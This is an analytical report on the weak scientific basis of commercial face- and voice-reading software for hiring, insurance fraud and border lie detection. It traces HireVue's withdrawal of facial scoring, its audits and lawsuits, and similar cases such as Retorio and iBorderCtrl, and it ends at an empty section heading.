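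Two features of the study may have inflated the results. Cowen and colleagues told viewers to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had held back. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, also worked at Hume AI, a company that has sold software for measuring expression. The researchers acknowledged, however, that individuals varied too much for the findings to support versions of the classic theory that treat facial movements as diagnostic of an emotion.

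Support has therefore grown since 2019 for one of the industry's claims, that software can estimate how an audience reacts on average. Affectiva made this kind of estimate for advertisers, although its software would need its own test. The richer approach does not validate Microsoft's service, which applied the old labels to individual faces. A company that replaces six labels with thirty has to support thirty claims, each about a feeling that may be rarer than anger and harder to check.

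### Personality from interviews and photographs

Personality lasts longer than a mood, so developers can at least compare a personality score with a questionnaire, the opinions of people who know the person, or what happens to the person years later. These comparisons often give different results.

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues studied mock interviews and found that models trained on interviewers' ratings did better than those trained on self-reports. They trained models on one set of interviews and tested them on the others, which is a harder test than holding back a few people from the same set. They also recruited 99 more people to see how much scores changed when someone was interviewed again. Reliability was mixed for the models trained on interviewers' ratings, and there was little evidence of it for those trained on self-reports.

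The models' partial success supports the claim that software trained to imitate interviewers can partly do so when assessing new applicants. It is not evidence that facial movements in particular were informative, because the models used them together with words and tone of voice.

For *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These estimates, which they called the Photo Big 5, predicted the rank of the business school a person had attended, as well as pay, seniority and later career moves. They correlated only modestly with grades and test scores, and added about as much to predictions of career outcomes as those did.

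This is the best evidence so far that a score taken from a face can predict something an employer cares about, a claim that had much less support in 2019. But it is not good evidence that the score measures personality. The software was trained on photographs of volunteers who had filled in personality questionnaires, and its estimates matched their answers only loosely.

A photograph could predict pay in other ways. Graduates with more money may hire better photographers. Managers may also promote people whose faces they like, and a program that had learned their tastes would then predict promotion very well without measuring character. An employer who hired by that score would copy other employers' prejudices and would still see the high scorers do well a few years later. Guenzel and colleagues warned that using such scores to screen applicants raises concerns about discrimination.

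Researchers could test the score better by photographing everyone in the same chair under the same light, a change that nearly eliminated people's ability to guess wealth from faces in the work Todorov described. They could also check the score against results that managers' preferences can't influence, such as the number of errors in anonymously marked work. If the score still predicted those results, there would be a much stronger case that it reflects personality.

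Guenzel and colleagues also suggested that photographs may be harder to manipulate than questionnaires. That seems doubtful once applicants know their photographs are being scored, since they can quickly change a LinkedIn picture.

### Lies and microexpressions

Claims about lying often rest on microexpressions, which last a fraction of a second and supposedly show emotions a liar is trying to hide. Barrett and colleagues report that agents of the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, learned to look for the classic expressions in the hope of spotting terrorists.

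For *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke studied how often microexpressions occur. They showed people pleasant, upsetting and neutral pictures, asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression, and examined 697 expressions frame by frame. Microexpressions appeared in 2% of them, and only in the upper or lower half of the face, so even software that detected every microexpression would find none in the other 98%.

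Even if a microexpression revealed a hidden emotion, it would not show that the person was lying. An honest traveller may be hiding her fear of missing a flight. People also mask feelings from an early age. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschool children who unwrapped a broken pair of sunglasses smiled and thanked the stranger who had given it to them.

Software does not have to be very accurate to detect lies better than people do. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) had AI models judge whether people in recordings were lying. In one comparison, the models judged most people to be lying, so they correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. With equal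 numbers of lies and truths, that is an accuracy of about 53%.

A seller could truthfully advertise that such a system "catches 86% of lies". If 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, the system would flag 43 of them, along with about 765 honest statements. Just over 5% of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 5% of statements picked at random.

The results varied with the setting, and in some experiments the AI judges leaned towards believing people instead. An accuracy figure from one setting may therefore not hold in another. For example, a figure measured on volunteers telling harmless lies in a laboratory may not apply to travellers at a border, where the European project iBorderCtrl proposed to use automated lie detection. Testing a system where it will be used requires an independent record of who lied there, which the 2026 study of job applicants lacked.

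## HireVue drops facial analysis, 2019 to 2026

When Barrett and colleagues published their review in 2019, HireVue was selling employers scores based partly on applicants' facial movements. The company had added automated assessments to its video-interview software in 2014. Harwell (2019) reported in the Washington Post article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* that the assessments had scored more than a million job seekers by autumn 2019.

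Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief psychologist, told Harwell that a standard 30-minute interview contained about six questions and could yield up to 500,000 data points. He said facial action units could make up 29% of a score, with the rest based on words and tone of voice. The software used applicants' faces to judge, for example, how they would behave around angry customers. Its reports covered qualities such as "personal stability", meaning the ability to cope with irritable customers or colleagues.

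Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, said the company trained the system by giving an employer's current staff, good and bad, the same interview and matching the recordings with data on their job performance, such as whether they had met their sales quotas. If Larsen was right, these models had better ground truth than emotion recognition usually has. But HireVue's auditors later explained that the company also sold ready-made models trained on evaluators' ratings, so the linguist Mark Liberman's guess that the software imitated human evaluators was right about those models.

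Customers mostly praised HireVue's speed. Hilton said its average hiring time had fallen from six weeks to five days, and Unilever credited HireVue with saving 100,000 hours of interviewing. Neither figure is evidence that the companies hired better people. Larsen said that the science supported the system and that most of its critics in AI research knew little about the psychology of work. HireVue declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said it was exploring the idea.

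### What EPIC's complaint alleged

On 6 November 2019 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused HireVue of deception for denying that it used facial recognition. People often misremember this as a charge that HireVue had lied about what its software could measure.

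HireVue had told applicants that it did not use facial recognition or track their features to identify them. The FTC's definition of facial recognition included software that analyses facial geometry to predict expressions or emotions. HireVue's software did that, so EPIC argued that the company had no reasonable basis for its denial.

The deception charge was a weak way to attack the product, because most people understand facial recognition to mean identifying someone, and HireVue's sentence can be read as denying only that. In an undated statement, HireVue repeated the denial and then said that its assessments used "expression recognition technology". It could therefore have answered the charge by changing its wording without changing the software. HireVue has since adopted more careful wording. In its *Frequently asked questions*, it now tells applicants that it never uses the recording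 to identify them, "which is sometimes referred to as 'facial recognition.'"

EPIC raised its doubts about the measurements in a separate charge of unfairness. Under American law, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. EPIC said that applicants lost privacy and sometimes jobs, and could not opt out. On benefits, it argued that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for using "secret, unproven algorithms" to assess emotional intelligence and the other qualities it claimed to measure. EPIC added that HireVue had not ensured the accuracy, reliability or validity of its assessments, a step that the voluntary Universal Guidelines for AI recommend.

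EPIC could have argued more directly that HireVue lacked a reasonable basis for claiming to measure emotional intelligence. HireVue would have had to answer that substantiation charge with studies. EPIC may have avoided it because HireVue made those claims mostly to employers, while EPIC was complaining on behalf of applicants.

The complaint contained no test showing that the scores were wrong. Such a test would have been very hard for an outsider to run, since HireVue kept its algorithms secret and did not give applicants their scores. EPIC also exaggerated the reach of the assessments when it wrote that 700 companies relied on them. About 700 companies had used the video-interview software, but HireVue sold automated scoring as an optional extra. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, put the share of customers using it at about 20%, according to Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring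 amid A.I. algorithm audit*, which would be around 140 companies. (The Post made a similar mistake about Goldman Sachs and had to publish a correction. The bank used the interviews but not the scores.)

The FTC appears never to have acted publicly on the complaint. EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, still listed no investigation, order or settlement in August 2026. The agency may have made private inquiries, but HireVue never had to defend its evidence in public. The company told Kahn that it had done nothing illegal.

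### When the software stopped scoring faces

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers. That was four months after EPIC's complaint and ten months before the announcement of 12 January 2021.

The announcement covered only new assessments. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by ORCAA, a firm HireVue had hired to examine its software, reports that HireVue was removing facial features from each existing model at that model's annual review and had not finished in December 2020. A model that passed its review in February 2020 could therefore have kept scoring faces until February 2021, a month after the announcement.

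HireVue also changed its help pages for employers. In one undated version, it lists facial expressions, eye movements and tone of voice among the factors in a score. In another, it tells employers that the software scores only language. In both, HireVue describes the approach as validated and gives the number of data points as about 25,000.

### How a face could be 29% of a score and add 0.25%

HireVue's own figures for the importance of faces seem to contradict each other. According to EPIC, the company said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score, which fits Mondragon's 29%. But in January 2021 Lindsey Zuloaga, the chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

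The larger percentages describe what went into a score, and the smaller ones describe how much its predictions improved. Both can be true if faces and words contain much of the same information. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". An applicant who talks warmly about helping customers is probably smiling too, so analyzing her smile adds little to a prediction already based on her words.

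The effect is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the correlation between a score for the applicant's words and later job performance, *f* the same correlation for a score based on the face, and *o* the correlation between the two scores. If the software combines them in the best possible proportions, the correlation *R* between the combined score and performance is given by

*R*² = *w*² + (*f* − *o* × *w*)² / (1 − *o*²)

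The last term is the incremental validity of the face. It is zero whenever *f* equals *o* × *w*, even if the face alone predicts performance quite well. The best weights for face and words are in the ratio (*f* − *o* × *w*) to (*w* − *o* × *f*).

Here are two jobs with invented correlations.

| | Ordinary job | Customer-facing job |
|---|---|---|
| Words and performance (*w*) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Face and performance (*f*) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
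| Words and face (*o*) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Face's share of the weight | 10% | 31% |
| Words and face together (*R*) | 0.401 | 0.416 |
| Improvement over words alone | 0.25% | 3.9% |

These are close to HireVue's figures, so the company may have been telling the truth both times. But the match depends on the face having a small weight in most jobs and a large one only in customer-facing jobs. If the software gave the face 30% of the weight in the ordinary job, the correlation would drop to 0.396, and the employer would do better to ignore faces.

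HireVue didn't explain how it had calculated any of these percentages. "Predictive power" might mean a correlation, the square of a correlation or something else. In its announcement, HireVue referred to a published review of its findings, but neither the announcement nor Zuloaga's accompanying post included any figures. She gave Kahn the percentages without saying how many models or applicants they were based on, or how accurate the models were before HireVue added faces. She also didn't give the correlation between the face score alone and job performance, which would matter most for the original claim. The 0.30 in the first column of the table is only an example value, and the real correlation could be close to zero.

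### The O'Neil audit

With its announcement, HireVue released the results of the audit by ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020, after HireVue had stopped building facial analysis into new models, so the audit can't have prompted that decision.

ORCAA audited only one use of HireVue's software, its ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, including dependability and adaptability, based on their recorded answers and game performance. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. The audit excluded HireVue's custom assessments, which might predict an applicant's sales, for example. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case and cautioned that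 this one was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. HireVue nevertheless called it "a representative use case" in its press release.

On validity, ORCAA asked whether the software gave applicants the scores they would have received from trained human reviewers or in psychometric tests, and concluded that it did. This agreement matters to an employer who wants to replace human reviewers, but ORCAA did not check whether the graduates with high scores turned out to be dependable or good at their jobs.

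Most of the audit was about fairness. The main legal test in American hiring is the four-fifths rule, which says a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the assessment meets the standard. ORCAA reported that HireVue checked its models this way before release and during use. Such checks can prevent serious discrimination, but passing them is not evidence that a score measures anything, because random scores would normally pass too.

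One of HireVue's fixes shows how hard it is to judge fairness from a single statistic. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, typically because the applicant had said too little. Very short answers such as "I don't know" came disproportionately from minority applicants, so the software referred their videos to human reviewers more often. HireVue closed this gap by letting the algorithm score short answers, but some minority applicants then lost the chance of a human reviewer. The equal referral rates do not show whether their scores became fairer.

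ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had made the fixes. ORCAA found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and HireVue quoted that sentence in its announcement. A reader who noticed only "work as advertised" would have taken it for a much broader endorsement.

### The Landers audit

The second audit examined validity in more depth. Richard Landers, an industrial-organisational psychologist (a specialist in the psychology of work and hiring), wrote HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020). He began with 18 hours of meetings and reading, collected 983 pages of documents and gave HireVue a draft to correct factual mistakes. He noted that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he had received.

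HireVue told him that its assessments had an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes at work across 20 studies of 83,569 people. That would be impressive. Of any two applicants, the one with the higher score would do better about 66% of the time, by the formula used earlier for faces and feelings.

But Landers could not tell exactly what the outcomes were, because the material he saw labelled them only "job performance", "turnover" and so on. He judged the description inadequate. Predicting who will leave a shop within six months is useful, but it isn't the same as predicting who will be good with customers. The individual correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Because 0.47 was a weighted average, a few large studies could account for most of it. The summary also doesn't discuss applicants' faces, so readers can't tell whether the models in the 20 studies used them.

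Two further studies had produced correlations of 0.50 to 0.60, but in these the software was predicting human evaluators' scores. HireVue said that a panel of eminent psychologists had reviewed this work, but it did not tell Landers who they were or which organisation had taken part.

The evaluators often disagreed. Landers reported agreement of 0.48 to 0.72, depending on which quality they were rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. He called this a bit lower than desirable and compared it with a typical reliability of 0.84 in published research on structured interviews, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. HireVue trained its models on the average of several ratings, but as with labellers of emotion, averaging does not remove mistakes that the evaluators share.

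HireVue also kept an interview question only if an algorithm could learn to predict the evaluators' ratings of the answers. Landers considered this rigorous, and it stops the company from using questions the software can't score. The rule also favours questions whose ratings are easy to imitate. If evaluators rated people with large vocabularies as more composed, an algorithm could easily learn that pattern, and HireVue would keep the question.

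The evidence for HireVue's games varied widely. Scores on the cognitive games correlated at 0.51 to 0.67 with established reasoning tests, which is good support for the claim that they measure cognitive ability. There was no information on the reliability of the emotional intelligence games, and HireVue had not compared its impulse control game with any existing measure. The personality game's emotional stability scale seemed to measure extraversion instead. EPIC's word "unproven" was therefore too sweeping for cognitive ability, but fair for some of what HireVue sold as emotional intelligence.

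Landers concluded that HireVue's claims were "generally justified" and that the company met or exceeded the standards of its industry. In April 2021, HireVue published a press release headlined *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments* (HireVue, 2021). The endorsement seems largely deserved for how HireVue analysed jobs and structured its interviews, but it does not support scoring faces, which neither auditor tested.

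### Why HireVue gave it up

In its press release, HireVue said it had acted "proactively" because advances in language processing meant that visual analysis added little. But according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), Parker acknowledged to reporters that the public outcry had influenced the decision. He said facial analysis had been of some use to customers, but "it wasn't worth the concern". ORCAA also recorded concerns that the feature might make applicants uncomfortable, and that the software might send people with head or face coverings to human review more often than others.

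These explanations are compatible. A company may well defend a feature that makes its predictions 20% better, but a gain of 0.25% is hardly worth even a little bad publicity. HireVue's account of its research is also plausible, since language models were improving quickly at the time. The company later built its scoring on RoBERTa, a model that researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington released in 2019.

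The research doesn't explain very well why HireVue dropped facial analysis when it did. The company had been selling automated assessments for more than five years, and Mondragon was still describing the role of facial action units to a national newspaper in the autumn of 2019. By the following March, HireVue had stopped building them into new models. The Post's investigation and EPIC's complaint came in between, within about two weeks of each other, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Since the FTC took no public action, the complaint probably mattered mainly because of the publicity it attracted and the risk of an investigation.

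The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act may also have contributed. The governor signed it in August 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020, two or three months before HireVue dropped the feature. Harwell writes that the law requires employers to tell applicants how an AI hiring system works and get their consent before using it. Employers in Illinois would therefore have had to tell applicants that software would score their faces, which may have made the feature less attractive. Jaime Andrade, a sponsor of the bill, worried that accents or cultural differences could distort the results.

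The evidence that the law influenced HireVue's decision is only circumstantial. HireVue said it supported the Act, and none of its explanations for dropping facial analysis mentions it. The Act also did not require proof that a system was valid, so an employer could describe a worthless system accurately, get every applicant's consent and still comply.

The best-supported explanation is that facial analysis had become nearly useless to HireVue while it was attracting a lot of criticism. HireVue withdrew the feature but never retracted the claim behind it. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements had correlated with job performance in certain customer-facing roles, and that most of the time the information "wasn't necessary". John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Wired he was surprised that the company had dropped "a keystone feature" of its marketing.

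### From tone of voice to transcripts

On the day of the announcement, EPIC objected that HireVue would continue to analyse applicants' speech and intonation. The company gave up most of this analysis within nine months. On 30 September 2021, Zuloaga (2021), in *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology*, announced that new models would no longer use tone of voice or pauses, and that these features would be removed from older models as they came up for review. The reason was again that they added little to the analysis of applicants' words. Tone of voice had attracted less public anger than facial analysis, so this second removal lends some support to HireVue's explanation for the first.

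The same post advertised an improvement of almost 40% in "power to predict job-related competencies". HireVue was training these models to match trained evaluators' scores, so the claim seems to be that the software had become much better at imitating them. An employer could easily think the people she hired would be 40% better, or at least that the software would be 40% better at picking them.

Once HireVue relied on words alone, its software no longer inferred traits from smiles, which had been a doubtful step. But it also had no information about an applicant's answer beyond the transcript, even when the transcript was wrong.

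### The lawsuits over biometric data and lie detection

Applicants whom the software had assessed in earlier years could still sue. In *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), Kristen Deyerler, who had applied to Varsity Tutors in September 2019, accused HireVue of scanning the geometry of her face without the written consent that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires. The act provides damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or wilful one. Her lawyers cited Mondragon's 29%, a figure once used to promote the software as sophisticated, as evidence that HireVue had scanned faces.

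HireVue replied that nine of the ten interviews at issue had not collected any visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). That is plausible, as most customers never bought the automated scoring. In February 2024 the court still allowed most of the claims to proceed, as Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* explains. In late 2025 the judge rejected another attempt to dismiss the case. Two months later, on 20 January 2026, the two sides jointly ended it before any trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Even a victory for the applicants would have established only that HireVue needed their consent, without testing the accuracy of the scores.

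In Baker v. CVS Health, an applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue interview under a Massachusetts law against lie-detector tests in hiring. The law applies to devices that purport to detect deception or assess honesty, so an employer who buys an "integrity" score could break the law because of what the seller claims, even if the score is meaningless. A federal judge allowed the case to go forward in February 2024.

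### The complaint against Intuit

A newer dispute concerns the transcripts. On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a woman identified as D.K. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. D.K. is deaf and Pawnee, and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and led a team of tax preparers.

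In 2024 a manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview. She requested captions typed by a person. Intuit told her that HireVue's software offered subtitles, but she found no such option when she began the interview and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her. She later received written feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

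The ACLU argues that speech-recognition software probably garbled D.K.'s answers before HireVue's scoring system analysed them. It cites a study in which several such programs got an average of half the words wrong when transcribing deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Intuit's own software had previously marked her down for departing from a script she was following, because it couldn't recognise all her words.

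HireVue had said in 2021 that its new transcription service got fewer than 10% of words wrong and had done well in tests with non-native speakers. Zuloaga did not mention any test with deaf speakers. An average error rate can be low even if the software fails a small group completely. If 1 applicant in 200 has half her words transcribed wrongly and the rest have 5% wrong, the overall rate is 5.2%.

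The ACLU's case has an important gap because D.K. never saw a score. She inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written it. Many employers used HireVue only to record interviews, and if Intuit did not use automated scoring for this job, transcript errors could not have lowered her score. The missing captions would still matter, because without them she had trouble following the questions. Neither agency appears to have published a decision by late 2026.

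### What HireVue claims now

By November 2026, HireVue was telling employers that it scored the transcript of an applicant's answers and ignored facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. Its newer claims are about results at work. HireVue's *Better hiring science means better hiring results* advertises more than 1,300 validation studies and states that high-scoring early-career candidates are more than three times as likely to receive high performance ratings, and that retention over 180 days differs by 33% between the best-fit and worst-fit retail hires.

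These claims are easier to test than a claim to read emotional intelligence from a face, because an employer has records of ratings and resignations. But the page leaves out whom the high scorers were three times as likely to outperform and how common high ratings were. The first claim would be true if 6% of high scorers and 2% of low scorers earned high ratings, or if 75% and 25% did. The 33% difference in the second claim is also ambiguous. If 80% of the best-fit hires stayed for 180 days, the share of worst-fit hires who stayed could be 60% or 47%, depending on whether the difference is relative or in percentage points.

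## Other withdrawals, 2020 to 2023, and what forced them

HireVue removed a feature but stood by the claim behind it. Five other sellers and research groups came under similar pressure between 2020 and 2023. One company removed working software, two organisations deleted an announcement, and the others conceded almost nothing.

### Harrisburg's criminal-face software

In early May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict "if someone is a criminal based solely on a picture of their face". In a press release quoted in Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020), the university said the software was 80 percent accurate, had "no racial bias" and would help the police prevent crime. Professors Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian had developed it with Jonathan Korn, a PhD student who had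 served in the New York police.

The university had not yet published the research, so outsiders could not check which photographs the team had used or whom it had counted as a criminal. Faception had advertised the same 80% figure four years earlier, with as little detail.

The claim about race needed separate evidence, because software can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. Suppose it classifies photographs of 1,000 people from each of two groups. In the first group, 500 people have convictions, and the software flags 400 of them along with 100 of the other 500. In the second, 200 people have convictions, and it flags 100 of them along with 100 of the other 800. It is right 80% of the time in both groups, but it wrongly flags 20% of the people without convictions in the first group and 12.5% in the second.

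By 7 May the university had deleted the announcement after a backlash, as Business Insider's *Researchers said their 'unbiased' facial recognition could identify potential future criminals* (2020) reported. According to i-SCOOP, the university replaced it with a notice that it would update the release once the research paper came out, which left the claim pending.

The paper was due to appear in a book from the scientific publisher Springer Nature. In June a growing coalition of AI researchers wrote an open letter asking Springer to drop the paper and all publishers to refuse similar work. Hao's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* covers the letter. Springer answered that it had never accepted the paper. It said the series editor had decided on 16 June to reject it and had told the paper's researchers on 22 June, just as the letter was becoming public.

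If those dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, though the editor may well have known about the uproar in May. The letter addressed a wider problem, since rejecting one paper could not stop other teams from training software on convictions and submitting the results elsewhere.

### A bookshelf changes a personality score

Harrisburg's critics had no software to examine, but in February 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published a test of software that employers were already using to pre-screen applicants. The software, sold by the Munich start-up Retorio, scored people in video interviews on the Big Five personality traits. Retorio promised employers a behavioural profile of each person "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity".

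The journalists made several hundred clips in two ways, changing only one thing in each comparison. In one set, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. The journalists later explained both methods in Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a handbook for other reporters.

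The altered recordings were a stricter test than the actress's performances. Even a good actress will not repeat an answer exactly, and the software might react to a slightly different smile. When a producer edits a bookshelf into the background of a man's recording, his face, words and voice stay the same. As long as the software gives an unaltered clip the same score twice, any difference between the original and edited clips' scores must come from the bookshelf.

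Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes some of the results.

| What changed | How the personality scores changed |
|---|---|
| The actress put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| The actress put on a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| A bookshelf or art appeared behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| Producers darkened a video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
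| Producers altered the sound | Little change |

Putting on glasses does not make anyone less conscientious, so at least one of the actress's two scores was wrong. The journalists could show this without establishing how conscientious she actually was, and without access to the algorithm or the training data. Such a test can only count against a product, because software that ignored the bookshelf could still judge character badly.

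A small shift in scores can matter a great deal when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, a bookshelf raises them by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of their spread), and the employer invites the top fifth of applicants. An applicant picked at random would have a 20% chance of being invited in front of a bare wall and about a 37% chance in front of the books.

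Inverse saw a hint of racial bias in the result for the darkened video, but darkening a whole picture is different from changing a person's skin colour, and the software may have been reacting to poor light. That would still be unfair to applicants with a cheap camera or a dim room.

According to Inverse, Retorio replied that such things also count in an ordinary job interview. This is partly true, since human interviewers notice glasses and bookshelves, and a model trained on people's impressions will probably learn to reproduce them. But employers could already get those impressions from a human interviewer. Retorio was inviting them to "de-bias" their decisions and selling them a profile of the applicant's behaviour, which a bookshelf is not part of.

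Retorio defended the scores and kept selling them. The broadcaster's handbook doesn't name the company, but it shows that the method works well on other kinds of systems. In a later investigation, the broadcaster tested four commercial systems that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Two of them gave a bare-chested male reporter a low score, then a very high one when he covered part of his chest with a black bra.

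### Lemonade's non-verbal cues

Customers who make a claim with Lemonade, an online insurer based in New York, record a video on their phones explaining what happened. On 24 May 2021 the company brought trouble on itself by boasting on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for signs of fraud and could "pick up non-verbal cues that traditional insurers can't", according to the text preserved by Input.

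Bloomberg (2021) reported that other users accused Lemonade of racial discrimination, among other things. Luke Stark, who studies attempts to read character from faces, told Vice that such systems "don't work period" and that companies were always tempted to brag about doing something new and fancy. Lemonade deleted the thread that Wednesday, after Vice's story appeared, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade's Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021).

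In a blog post the same day, Lemonade said that it did not use emotion recognition and never let AI decline a claim automatically. It said that "non-verbal cues" had been a bad choice of words for facial recognition that flagged people who made claims under several identities. Matching faces is a different task from judging honesty, and a company can check the matches against identity documents.

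Tim Bixby, the chief financial officer, went further the next day. He told Claims Journal that readings of this kind "have been shown to be easily flawed and not to be relied upon", which was blunter than anything HireVue said about scoring faces.

It is still unclear whether Lemonade removed a feature or only its description of one. If the tweet was accurate, the company had a lie detector of sorts and should have removed it. There was nothing to remove if the tweet advertised a capability that the software never had, as the blog post implied. But "non-verbal cues" does not normally mean matching faces, and Input reported that the company's denials contradicted its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. No outsider examined the software, so we can confirm only that Lemonade withdrew the wording.

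### The lie detector at the border

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that included a lie detector for travellers. Before the trip, travellers were to answer questions from an animated border guard on their own computers while a webcam filmed them. At the border, a real guard would scan a code and see a score out of 100.

Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built the lie detector. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe how it works. The software follows 38 features, most of them small movements of the eyes, face and head, and summarises them for each second of video. A neural network gives every second a number between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average

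*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the numbers for the usable seconds. An answer that scores 0.05 or more counts as deceptive and one that scores −0.05 or less as truthful. The software leaves anything in between unclassified.

O'Shea and colleagues call these movements microgestures and distinguish them from microexpressions. A microgesture, such as an eye going from open to half closed, doesn't have to mean anything by itself. The rarity of microexpressions therefore doesn't refute their approach, and neither does one objection in *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019), that researchers usually film microexpressions at about 200 frames a second and this system used 30. But a network that learns its own signs of lying, without a theory of what they should be, depends completely on the examples it is trained on.

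Those examples came from 32 people. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless things and answered 13 questions truthfully under their own names. The other 17 received false identities and short life stories, and an accomplice of the researchers slipped a forbidden item into their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The network may have learned to recognise people struggling to remember a birthplace they had just been given, a difficulty that a real smuggler travelling under his own name would not have.

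The researchers divided the recordings into 86,586 one-second pieces. They trained the network on most of the pieces and tested it on the rest. It was about 96% accurate, but the training data included other seconds from the same people. They then ran nine tests, each on one honest participant and one liar whose recordings were left out of the training data. Average accuracy fell to 76% for the honest participants and 74% for the liars. Individual results ranged from 38% to 100% among the honest participants and from 10% to 100% among the liars.

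Nine liars are too few to establish much. Their results had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so a rough 95% range for the true average is

74 ± 2.31 × 34 / √9 ≈ 74 ± 26

which runs from 48% to 100% and includes the 50% that a coin would achieve. The range for honest participants, 57% to 94%, lies above chance. Even this is probably generous, because O'Shea and colleagues had adjusted the cut-offs by hand using data from the same experiment. They called the work a first stage, and acknowledged that they had too little training data and too few women and people of Asian or Arabic background. It was a reasonable pilot study for a laboratory, and very thin support for a trial at a border.

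Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik asked what would happen if the averages held in practice. With 50 liars among 1,000 travellers, the system would catch about 37 of them and accuse 232 honest people, so about one accusation in seven would be correct. A quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for half the accusations to be correct.

For The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four answers false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that this suggested she needed further checks, but he did not carry them out. She learned her result only by requesting her data under European privacy law.

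One traveller's results can't establish a system's error rate, but the reporter's are consistent with the developers' own figures. If the software wrongly rejects 24% of honest answers, as the laboratory average implies, an honest person who answers 16 questions should expect about four rejections, which is how many she got. "75 percent accuracy" should therefore give an honest traveller little reassurance.

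Nobody has published accuracy figures from the border. *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019), an article from CORDIS, the EU's research-information service, had announced trials at four crossing points. The project's closing report, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, mentions "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and says the work "validated the basic concept", but gives no figures. In March 2020 the European Commission, answering a *Parliamentary question* (2020), said that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had never planned to pilot a working system. That answer does not account for The Intercept's reporter, who was not on the staff.

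Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, argue that a system like this is justified only if it outperforms experienced people. They cite a study in which trained parole officers detected lies with 77% accuracy, slightly above the software's laboratory result. The comparison is loose because the officers and the software were tested on different liars, but the developers had not shown that their software would do better than a well-trained guard.

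### The court case over iBorderCtrl's documents

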